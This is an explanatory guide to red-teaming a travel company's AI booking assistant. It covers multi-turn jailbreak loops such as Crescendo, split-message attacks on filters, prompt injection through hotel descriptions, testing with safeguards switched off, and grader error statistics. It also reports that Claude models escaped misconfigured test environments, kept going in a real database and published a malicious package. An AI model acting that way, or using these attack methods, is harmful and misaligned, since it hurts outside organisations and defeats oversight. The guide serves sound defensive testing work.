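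| Unreleased model without safeguards | Early capabilities and the underlying risk | The released product's safety, or the model's full abilities, since it is harder to use before its later training |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses, and what other guardrails need to catch | The released product's safety |
| Unreleased model with safeguards in the model and the system | Whether some of the system's filters work | Possibly the effect of account bans and monitoring |
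| Released product | Everything a user meets, including bans and monitoring | Problems before users can reach them |

The travel company can't start at the first stage, because the provider trains the model before selling access to it. It can start near the second by calling the provider's API without the company's system prompt or filters. This takes few resources and shows what the company's guardrails will have to stop, but some findings will no longer apply once those guardrails are in place. The staging server corresponds roughly to the third stage.

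The fourth stage comes too late to inform the decision to release. The company can approximate it by installing the finished version on its production servers and admitting only the testers' accounts. Bans, rate limits and monitoring then run before any customer has access.

Microsoft's guide recommends testing with and without safeguards to see how much they help. If an attack works 30% of the time without the output filter and 29% with it, the filter does almost nothing against that attack. The guide also asks teams to report which endpoint they tested and, if it wasn't the production endpoint, to consider repeating the test in production.

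### Exploring by hand

A person with an ordinary account can begin without special tools. She first uses the assistant as a customer would, to learn what it can do and how it refuses. Then she tries simple attacks. When one partly works, she changes one thing at a time, such as the language or the story she tells. If she gets something she shouldn't, she repeats the attack in several new conversations to see whether the first result was luck.

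Microsoft's guide has testers record the date, the input, the output or a screenshot, and an ID for the exchange if there is one. A shared spreadsheet is often enough, and it lets testers borrow one another's ideas. In the guide's approach, testers start with open-ended exploration and list the harms they find, which can reveal problems nobody had anticipated. Later rounds use that list. Switching testers between harms brings new perspectives, but they need time to learn each new assignment.

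Exploration is good for finding surprises but likely to miss rare failures, because one person can make only a few hundred attempts a day. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that red-teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material, and recommend letting them stop when they need to and supporting their mental health.

### Letting a program write the attacks

An automated loop makes many more attempts. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* explains how the loop works in PyRIT, the company's free red-teaming toolkit.

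1. The team chooses a goal, such as learning Ben's destination while logged in as Ana.
2. A second language model writes an attack. It might claim that Ana is Ben's wife and needs to pack for him.
3. PyRIT sends the attack to the assistant.
4. A scorer, often another language model, judges whether the reply achieves the goal.
5. If it doesn't, the attacking model reads the reply and tries something else, perhaps asking who else is on Ana's flight. The loop stops when it succeeds or reaches a limit on turns.

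PyRIT includes several multi-turn attacks. Crescendo starts with a harmless question and escalates gradually. After a refusal, it goes back a step and tries a different angle. Another attack splits a request across several messages so that no single message looks unsafe, which makes it a good test of an input filter that reads only the newest message.

Microsoft advises using an attacking model without content moderation, since a moderated one may refuse to write attacks. The travel company should also tell the base model's provider before testing starts, because thousands of attacks from one customer could look like misuse.

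The loop costs more than sending fixed prompts because it makes more requests and needs a second model. In Microsoft's sample runs, a two-turn attack took 16 seconds with the basic loop and 55 seconds with Crescendo. At 16 seconds each, 1,000 attacks in a row would take about four and a half hours, so they could run overnight. Promptfoo estimates that a red-team run costs from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

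Grading is a weak point, and a count of successes can include replies that didn't achieve the goal. In a sample run from Microsoft's *HTTP Target*, the goal was to get instructions for cashing a fake cheque. The grader recorded a success but wrote that the reply "does not yet provide explicit instructions". The request had also limited replies to 50 tokens, so the reply broke off mid-sentence.

For some goals, the travel company doesn't need a model to grade the results. It could book Ben a trip to Tórshavn, the capital of the Faroe Islands, and send no other test customer there. Ordinary code can then search every reply for "Tórshavn". This search would miss a reply that described the town without naming it, so a person should still read all the reported successes and a sample of the failures.

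### Connecting a tool to an endpoint

garak is an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, which Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, introduces to developers. To connect garak to the partner API, the tester writes a short configuration file. It contains the endpoint's address, a template of the request with placeholders for the attack and the agency's key, and the name of the field that holds the reply. garak takes the key itself from an environment variable, a value stored outside the file. Promptfoo's *HTTP/HTTPS API* describes much the same arrangement.

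Promptfoo also lets the tester describe the application's purpose. The example in its *Getting started* is a travel agent whose anonymous user should not be able to see information about anyone else. Promptfoo generates several hundred attacks, and a specific description improves both the attacks and the grading. The team can paste in most of the threat model it has already written.

The tool's configuration can distort the results. If the tool reads only the reply field and the partner API returns Ben's itinerary in another field, it will record a harmless answer. The team should save and search the whole response.

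Error codes can make the attack success rate look higher than it is. garak can skip any attack that gets an error code on a list the tester provides. If the company's input filter returns one of those codes when it blocks an attack, the results leave out that blocked attack.

Some of PyRIT's attacks need to be able to edit the target's conversation history, but Microsoft notes that PyRIT's generic HTTP target doesn't handle history. In the fake-cheque run, the request template had room for only one message, so the model probably received the second attack without the first, although PyRIT printed them as one conversation. A team that wants to test the tenth turn on the partner API will have to write code that passes the conversation number along.

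These tools also focus on what the model writes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that PyRIT has no built-in way to run an agent's tools or to validate that a system enforces its rules. The model's reply doesn't prove whether a refund was paid, even if it says that one was issued or refused, so after each run the team has to compare the transcripts with the test copy's booking and payment records.

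### Letting a program operate the page

PyRIT and Promptfoo can both control a browser through Playwright, a tool for automating web pages. In the example from Microsoft's *Generic Playwright Target*, the program counts the assistant's messages on the page, types an attack into the box and clicks the send button. It then waits for a new message and reads it. An attack sent this way to the booking assistant would be subject to the page's own checks and every guardrail on the server, just as a customer's message is.

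Testing through the web page with a program is slower than calling the endpoint, and it can fail when the page changes. The program finds the text box and the send button by their names in the page's code. If a web designer renames the button, the program will wait for a reply that never comes, and a poorly written script might record the missing reply as a blocked attack. To catch this, the tester can ask a harmless question after every 20 attacks. If the assistant doesn't answer, she discards the results since the last harmless question it answered and repairs the script.

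A browser program also misses parts of the page. According to Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_target.PlaywrightTarget*, messages can contain only text and images, so PDF tickets need a separate test. Microsoft's example reads back only text, so it would miss a broken picture that had just sent a customer's travel dates to a stranger's server. Promptfoo's *Browser Provider* can also save a screenshot and the page's final HTML, which might contain the picture's address.

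Promptfoo warns that its browser program may time out if the chat box is inside an iframe, a page embedded in another page. The hotel chain's widget may well work this way. Promptfoo suggests opening the embedded page directly, which gets the test running but leaves out the hotel's own page, so someone should still try the widget by hand where guests will use it.

A faster way to test a page that has no public API is to capture the request that the tester's browser sends when she submits a message, replace the message with a placeholder, and have a program resend the request with a different attack each time. Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_target.HTTPTarget* describes a PyRIT component for this purpose. The captured request may contain the tester's login cookie, which identifies her session, so the team has to store the request as carefully as a password.

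This method tests the endpoint behind the page but not the page itself, and testers should note this in the results. For the booking assistant, it is also a quick way to find checks that run only in the browser. The tester puts a message that the page rejected into a captured request, sends it, and sees whether the server accepts it.

### Sending the same attacks through two channels

In a paired test, the team prepares a fixed list of messages and a comparable account on each channel. It sends each message through both channels within a few minutes, in a new conversation each time, and alternates which channel goes first. It saves the replies and the server's logs, and someone who doesn't know which channel each reply came from grades the replies. The number of messages needed depends on the size of the difference the team wants to detect.

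An automated loop doesn't work well here because each attack depends on the previous reply, so the two channels would soon receive different messages. The team can instead run the loop on one channel, save the messages, and replay them on both.

When a team replays successful attacks on a second channel, it also needs to repeat them on the original one. Suppose 1,000 saved attacks each have a 2% chance of working on either channel. Running them once on the chat page would produce about 20 successes. If the team then sent only those 20 through the partner API, it would probably see none succeed and might conclude that the API was much safer. But those 20 attacks would be just as likely to fail if the team repeated them on the chat page.

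Attacks that a loop develops against one channel may work better against that channel's guardrails than against the other's, so half of the attacks on the list should be developed against each channel. A paired test takes at least twice as many requests as a test of one channel, and it can't cover features that only one channel has, such as uploads or links that fill in the chat box.

### Work that automation left to people

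By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that as products grew in number and complexity, testing them entirely by hand became impractical. Automating tests with PyRIT let the team try more attacks and estimate how likely a particular failure was.

People still decided which risks mattered, designed attacks on whole systems and defined new kinds of harm. They also judged replies that a model couldn't grade reliably. Language models recognised hate speech and explicit sexual content well, but did less well in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. At the travel company, the equivalent expert is the employee who handles refund disputes, because she knows whether a reply promises something the company would have to honour.

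Testing across languages and cultures needs human judgement as well. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, although their later training had been only in English. The team didn't know whether this would hold for languages with less text to learn from. It also argued that testers have to redefine harm for different cultures.

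In other operations, the team posed as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, and held long conversations with chatbots. The booking assistant may receive similar messages from bereaved customers. An automated grader can check whether the reply mentions a helpline, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think only people can judge how the reply would feel to the person receiving it.

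Their paper is from January 2025, so some of it may be out of date. In 2026, CodeWall's AI agent found and combined ordinary software faults in McKinsey's Lilli, so attacks on whole systems seem to need less human help than they did. The argument about distressed customers depends less on how capable the tools are.

The two approaches also work well in sequence. Before releasing the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had people explore it freely, and they found gaps, including jailbreaks for sexual images. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI then used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts based on the testers' own. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model that wrote requests for DALL-E 3 had refused the bad prompts or rewritten them adequately. This let OpenAI easily repeat tests for the problems people had found.

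### A plan for the booking assistant

The travel company can follow the same sequence, using different tools for each interface.

| | API only | Web UI only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring by hand | Requests written by hand, with an agency's key | Chat page, including uploads, links and saved notes | Both, starting with the chat page |
| Automated loop | Partner API | Endpoint behind the page, through captured requests | Full run on one endpoint, smaller run on the other |
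| Program operating the page | Not needed | A few hundred of the most promising attacks | A few hundred of the most promising attacks |
| Paired test | Two agencies with different settings, or an old and a new endpoint | Chat page and hotel chain's widget | Chat page and partner API, then the other channels |
| Refund code without the model | With an agency's identity | With a customer's session | With each |
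| Final check in production | Live endpoint, ordinary agency key | Live page, ordinary customer account | Each live channel |
| What the plan may still miss | How agencies' software displays replies | Rare faults in the page's own code | Attacks that combine the two channels |

The loop makes the most attempts, so it should run on the interface where each attempt takes the least time. Only its best attacks and a few that the server blocked then go to the slower browser program, to check that the page behaves the same way. If the company offers only an API, the agencies own the web pages. The company could ask one agency for permission to test through its chat window, because a reply that is harmless as data may still contain a dangerous link when the agency's software displays it.

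A company with both an API and a chat page needs more manual testing. An automated scan of a single endpoint won't find that a booking reference returned by the API works as proof of identity on the chat page. Someone who knows both threat models has to take the reference from the API and try it in the chat.

If time runs short, the browser program is probably the first thing to drop, because a person can explore the page and the loop can test the server. Neither the browser program nor the loop can replace the person.

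### Switching safeguards off, and on again

In May 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse that OpenAI was building for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. They attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met roughly once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

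OpenAI found the end-to-end tests especially useful. They revealed faults in the product's configuration that let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. A test of the moderation filter alone could easily miss such a fault, because the filter may work correctly but never receive some of the content. The travel company would have the same problem if its filter checked chat messages but not custom instructions.

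OpenAI gave the testers help that no ordinary attacker gets, including versions of the model with some guardrails removed and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off certain safeguards and its system for banning accounts. When every safeguard is running, testers may learn only that something blocked their attack. With one switched off, they can see whether the next would have stopped the attack on its own. Bans would have constantly interrupted the testers, since their work consisted of sending forbidden requests.

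OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without this help. A test with safeguards off therefore shows how the rest of the system behaves, and the team has to repeat the attack with every safeguard on to learn what a customer could do.

Bans can make an attack much harder. Suppose a tester triggers 400 warnings while developing an attack on the booking assistant, and the company normally suspends an account after 25. A real attacker would need 16 accounts, which is a small nuisance if an account requires only an email address but a serious obstacle if it requires a verified payment card. Towards the end of its work with OpenAI, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags before it found a universal attack. It concluded that monitoring would probably catch an attacker who tried the same thing and that a ban would eventually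 follow, though this was a prediction because bans were turned off during the testing.

The travel company can check such a prediction by repeating the attack in two ways. First, the tester sends the whole series of failed attempts from an ordinary account and notes when the company suspends it. Then she sends only the finished attack from a new account. If that works, bans offer little protection once someone posts the attack on a forum, because anyone who copies it needs only one message.

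During the final run, testers should also check the server's logs to confirm that every safeguard is active. Otherwise, a filter that an engineer turned off for an earlier test could still be off at release.

### Keeping tests away from other people's systems

A test can harm outsiders if the system being tested can act on the world. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Anthropic had reviewed its past tests after OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data.

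Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic blamed the access to real systems on misconfigured test environments run by third parties.

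The models behaved differently from one another when they reached real systems. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Opus 4.7 obtained login details, got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was genuine. A team therefore can't rely on a model to recognise that it has left the test environment, or to stop when it does.

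The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. The earliest happened in April, months before anyone at Anthropic found them, and two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. If so, isolation matters most when a team tests with safeguards switched off.

A booking assistant is much less likely to break into a database, but without breaking into anything it could still cancel a real passenger's seat or send a hotel hundreds of emails. The attack tool needs limits too, because Promptfoo's scanner runs on the tester's own computer and can attack any endpoint that computer can reach. Even an address copied from a tool's instructions could belong to somebody. Internet authorities reserve a few names, such as example.com, for documentation, but garak's sample configuration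 uses a similar name ending in .ai that isn't one of them.

For the booking assistant, the team could take these precautions:

- Replace the payment, email and airline services with stand-ins that record each request and return a realistic answer.
- Use invented customers, and keep production keys off the test machines.
- Block all outgoing connections except to a short list of addresses, such as the provider's API and the testers' own web server. The network has to enforce this, since a sentence in a prompt can't.
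- Before the first attack, try to reach an outside address that the company owns. The attempt should fail. Repeat this check after every change to the configuration.
- Watch the connections while the tests run, and stop the run automatically if an unexpected address appears.
- Get permission from anyone whose systems the test will touch, including the hotel chain whose website carries the widget.

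These precautions conflict with Microsoft's advice to test in production, where the tools are real. The company can run its thousands of automated attacks in the isolated copy and only a few dozen on the live channels. During the live tests, the server can send tool requests from the testers' accounts to the stand-ins. That leaves only the connection to the real payment service, which the team can test with one or two small refunds to a company card.

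## Measuring failures by channel and deciding whether to release

After the tests, the travel company has several thousand transcripts and a release date. Its managers will want to know how many attacks worked, and the answer depends on what the team counts.

### Attempts and scenarios

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models. About 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. The average success rate per session was 12.7%. Every model eventually did everything on the organisers' list of forbidden behaviours, so the success rate across all pairs of model and behaviour was 100%.

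The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeeded. It gives a rough idea of how long an attacker would have to keep trying. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. For the booking assistant, a scenario could be one goal on one channel, such as learning Ben's destination through the chat page. This rate goes up as testers make more attempts, so it means little without the number of attempts per scenario.

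The two rates can lead to different repairs. Without additional safeguards, Opus 5 had nearly the same per-attempt rate in computer use and coding, just over 0.5%. But according to Anthropic, the successful attacks in computer use all came from one of 14 scenarios, while those in coding were spread over 13 of 40. Someone could start on the computer use problem by reading about 15 transcripts from that scenario. The coding problem looks more like a general weakness.

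The team should also calculate each rate separately for each channel. In the competition, attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and instructions hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a proportionally wider gap for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests, with 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for hidden instructions. A combined rate for the chat page and the hotel descriptions would depend mostly on how many attacks the team sent through each. TechRepublic adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a live product, because they don't account for how often people attack it.

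### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Gray Swan's November 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5 are a good check on this formula, although newer models do much better. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the results from Anthropic's chart. The last column of the table comes from an invented example.

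| Attempts | Measured success | Formula with p = 4.7% | Invented mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is badly wrong at a hundred attempts because it assumes that all targets are equally easy to break. In the invented mixture, 7.5% of attempts succeed against 63% of the targets, and none succeed against the other 37%. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 4.7%, but after a hundred attempts the attacker has broken nearly all the weak targets and is wasting effort on the rest.

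Three numbers aren't enough to establish that Opus 4.5 had two kinds of target, and a smoother spread of difficulty is more plausible. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the chance of success vary from request to request according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. In this model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than (1 − p)^N. The exponent α is smaller when more requests have a chance of success close to zero.

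The choice of curve matters for extrapolation. Between ten and a hundred attempts, the unbroken share for Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4% to 37%. If it fell by the same factor again, attackers would have broken 79% of the targets after a thousand attempts, whereas in the invented mixture the broken share stays at 63%. Extrapolation can work. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success at 1,000 attempts, with an average error under two percentage points. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exact curve, while agreeing that unequal chances slow the growth. The travel company would do better to measure at the number of attempts it expects an attacker to get.

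Attempts may also depend on one another. If ten versions of a trick fail, the eleventh will probably fail too, so the formula is again too pessimistic. But an attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than the formula predicts. The 4.7% rate isn't typical of what a bored customer might achieve, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls them "very strong".

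Anthropic reports that, on Gray Swan's later benchmark, the attack success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, about ten times the rate for a single attempt. Against GPT-5.6 Sol it was 20.0%, about six times the single-attempt rate.

Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. The same could happen with two channels. If the chat page suspends an account after 25 warnings and the partner API allows a key 500, the team should compare the page's rate at 25 attempts with the API's rate at 500.

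### A paired test with numbers

Suppose the team sends the same 200 attacks through the partner API and the chat page. These results are invented.

| | Fails on the chat page | Succeeds on the chat page |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails on the API** | 177 | 1 |
| **Succeeds on the API** | 19 | 3 |

Of the attacks tested, 22 (11%) succeed on the API and 4 (2%) on the chat page. An attacker who can use both has 23 successful attacks to choose from (11.5%). Fixing the one fault that appears only on the chat page would lower the combined rate to 11%, while fixing the 19 that appear only on the API would lower it to 2%.

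To test whether chance could explain the difference, the team can use only the 20 attacks that gave different results on the two channels, since the other 180 don't favour either. If the channels were equally easy to attack, each of the 20 would be as likely to succeed only on the API as only on the page, like the toss of a coin. An exact McNemar test calculates how often 20 tosses would split 19 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction. This happens in 42 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, or about one in 25,000, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

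A split at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would happen by chance five times in eight, so the team would need more attacks before it could say which channel was weaker.

The calculation assumes that the 20 attacks are independent. If 16 of the 19 were rewordings of one trick, the team would have found only four weaknesses on the API and one on the page, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance three times in eight. The team should group similar attacks before running the test. The test also doesn't explain the difference, so somebody still has to look for the cause in the server's logs.

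### When nothing gets through

Suppose an engineer repairs the API and 300 new attacks all fail. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. The team can find a 95% upper bound by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the success rate at which n attacks in a row would have only a 5% chance of all failing. The answer is close to 3/n, so 300 failed attacks give an upper bound of about 1%.

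Small tests therefore provide little evidence that failures are rare. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, but with no failures in 50 prompts, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each risk. That looks too low, because by the formula for repeated attempts, 10,000 independent prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and raising that chance to 99.99% would take about 92,000.

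The rule also requires independent tests. Sending one message 300 times gives a bound for that message alone. Ten attempts at the same scenario aren't ten independent tests either, so n should be 129 for Opus 5's zero failures across 129 browser scenarios, which gives a bound of about 2.3%.

More importantly, the bound covers only attacks like the ones the team tried. If all 300 were in English, they don't test how the application handles attacks in Portuguese, and no sample can include attacks that haven't been invented yet. Strictly, the bound would apply to real attacks only if the team had drawn its 300 at random from them, which it couldn't do because nobody has a list of them.

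### Errors by the grader

All these rates depend on correctly judging which attacks succeeded. In a large run, a program usually does the judging, and its errors can be larger than the differences the team wants to measure.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated graders with human judgements of 596 model responses. A classifier trained for the task flagged 97.4% of the responses that people called harmful (its recall), and people agreed that 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general language models given a short prompt had precisions between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

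These figures imply that people judged about 45% of the responses harmful. The classifier would have labelled 53% harmful, and the three language models 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao used small open models and didn't tune the prompts, so a larger grader with better instructions might do much better, but the travel company has to test its own grader to find out.

False alarms are a greater problem in a release test, where real failures should be rare. Suppose 2,000 replies from the booking assistant include 20 real failures. If Gao's classifier had the same error rates here, it would catch nearly all of the 20 and wrongly flag about 316 harmless replies. The team would report a failure rate of 17% when the true rate was 1%.

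Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) both recommend multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. This removes false alarms on average but doesn't add back the failures the grader missed. The precision also has to be measured on similar data. In the example with 2,000 replies, the precision would be about 6%, so a team that used the 83.5% instead would barely correct the error.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used about 6,600 human labels and found that four graders were only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. The researchers labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged, which probably removed most of the obvious refusals. The result therefore shows that graders can be unreliable on doubtful cases, but it does not estimate their accuracy over a whole test run.

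Other recent measurements also show that the failure rate depends on the grader. When *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) changed only the grader, keeping the same 900 responses and grading instructions, the share of responses counted as complying with a harmful request fell from 24.8% to 1.0%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed for 100% of goals when the check covered only refusal phrases, but for 50% with a stricter grader.

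Even if both channels use the same grader, the comparison can be distorted, because the grader's errors may depend on how replies look. For example, the chat page might begin each refusal with an apology while the API returns bare data. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a case in which changing the grader reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to a jailbreak. Under a rule-based grader, the jailbreak succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT grader, the figures were 64% and 36%.

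The team should use ordinary code to check results wherever it can. Anthropic seems to have moved in this direction. For the browser tests in the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic had Haiku 4.5 grade the attacks and accepted some false positives to get near-perfect recall. For Opus 5, a program in each test environment checked whether the injection had worked.

When a model has to do the grading, the 3/n rule also applies to a human check of its work. If the model passed 10,000 replies and a person reads a random 300 of them without finding a failure, the 10,000 could still include up to about 100 failures.

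### Recording what the team covered

A success rate covers only the channels that the team tested. The team therefore also needs a coverage record, which shows how it tested each channel for each harm and how thoroughly. The entries below are invented.

| Channel | Harm | Testing mode | Depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Another customer's travel details | By hand | Two testers, three days, up to 30 turns | One method found |
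| Endpoint behind the page | Another customer's travel details | Automated loop | 2,000 attacks, up to ten turns, English only | 4 confirmed successes |
| Partner API | Wrongful refund | Requests straight to the refund code | Seven requests for each of three agencies | No failures |
| Hotel descriptions | Cancellation nobody asked for | Planted instructions | 40 descriptions, one attempt each | 2 cancellations |
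| Hotel chain's widget | Another customer's travel details | None | None | Untested: no permission yet |

OWASP advises teams to set minimum coverage criteria before they start, including which parts of the system to test, how deeply and with how many attacks. The travel company might require at least a day of manual testing on every channel for its two worst harms, and 300 automated attacks on every endpoint. OWASP also tells testers to report untested categories explicitly, because "coverage gaps are findings". The widget's row therefore belongs in the report to the managers alongside the successful attacks. Otherwise the managers might assume that the widget had passed.

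The first two rows illustrate Microsoft's distinction between finding a harm and measuring how common it is. The manual testers found one method that worked, which proves that the fault exists, but they changed their approach as they went, so dividing that one success by the number of messages they sent would give a meaningless rate. The endpoint test gives a rate, 4 in 2,000, but only for the attacks its loop generated. The team could turn the manual finding into a measurement by writing 100 variations of the method and sending each through every channel.

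### A rule for release

OWASP says a test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and that teams should assume attackers already know the attacks. It also warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because testers seldom saw it. For the booking assistant, this suggests treating two kinds of failure differently.

Some failures should block release after a single confirmed case. They include any way to read or refund a stranger's booking, an endpoint that accepts requests without a valid key, and any way for an outsider to change the system prompt. Ordinary code is supposed to prevent these failures, so one successful attack means a check is missing or broken, and an attacker who finds the gap can probably use it at will. A reply that gives a suicidal customer dangerous advice should also block release. Permission checks can't prevent such replies, so the company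 has to fix the known cases and set a very low limit for the measured rate. A channel should also be blocked if its testing falls short of the minimum coverage.

For lesser failures, such as visa advice or a rude reply, the company can set a limit beforehand and compare it with the upper bound. Suppose the limit is 1% and one attack in 200 succeeds. The measured rate of 0.5% is below the limit, but the 95% upper bound is over 2%, so the team needs more tests or a better guardrail.

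A successful attack can be more acceptable if it triggers an alert that somebody can act on in time. If refunds take two days to reach a customer's card, an employee who sees the alert may be able to stop a wrongful one. An alert about leaked travel dates comes too late, because the attacker has already read them.

If the cause of a failure exists in only one channel, the company can deal with it there. If the hotel chain's widget loads pictures from unknown addresses and the chat page doesn't, the company can launch without the widget. It could also remove the dangerous function from a channel, such as by letting partner agencies look up bookings but not refund them until the permission checks work. If the fault is in the shared refund code, the company has to repair that code.

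The team retests a fix on every open channel with the original attack, several variations, the attacks that earlier fixes stopped, and some harmless requests to see whether the fix blocks honest customers. How many times it repeats the attack depends on how often the attack worked before the fix. If the attack succeeded one time in ten, five failed attempts in a row would happen 59% of the time even without a fix. The chance of 29 failed attempts in a row would be below 5%.

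A pass applies only to the version that the team tested. OWASP recommends running the tests regularly, and at least before deployment. The company could use the following list to decide which tests to repeat after a change.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New base model, or a provider's update under the same name | The main attacks on every channel, and the paired test |
| New system prompt or filter setting | Harms that it addresses, plus harmless requests, on every channel |
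| New tool or wider permission | The tool's code without the model, then attacks that try to misuse it |
| New channel, file type or source of content | Its own threat model, manual testing and a paired test with an existing channel |
| New account type or higher rate limit | Repeated attempts up to the new limit |
| Published attack on a similar product | That attack and variations of it, on every channel |

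The provider may not announce an update, so the company could also send a fixed set of about 100 attacks through each channel every week. A sudden change in the results would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody at the company had changed anything.

### Testing to the threshold

A fixed limit gives the team a reason to lower the measured failure rate in ways that don't make the assistant noticeably safer. If release requires a rate below 1%, engineers under pressure can write a filter that recognises the 300 attacks in the test set, choose a more lenient grader, add attacks that are easy to block, or stop testing as soon as the rate falls low enough.

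People who run such tests plan for this danger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* explains that Gray Swan's leaderboard would stay private partly to prevent overfitting to known attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. When no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in the computer-use test, even with 200 attempts, Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and planned stronger attacks.

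But a company without a limit still has to decide whether to release, and a few days before launch almost any failure rate can seem acceptable. If managers set the limit beforehand, they at least have to admit it when they change it. The objection is a good argument against releasing because of a low failure rate alone, but a company can still reasonably refuse to release when the rate is too high.

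The travel company can make the limit harder to game. One person writes a set of attacks that the engineers don't see, and the team uses it only for the release decision. Once the engineers have read those attacks to fix a failure, the set becomes part of the ordinary retests and someone writes a new one. The company locks in the grader, the minimum coverage and the limit at the same time. After the assistant passes, a tester who didn't help build it gets two more days to break it by any method in the threat models, and a single blocking failure still stops the release.
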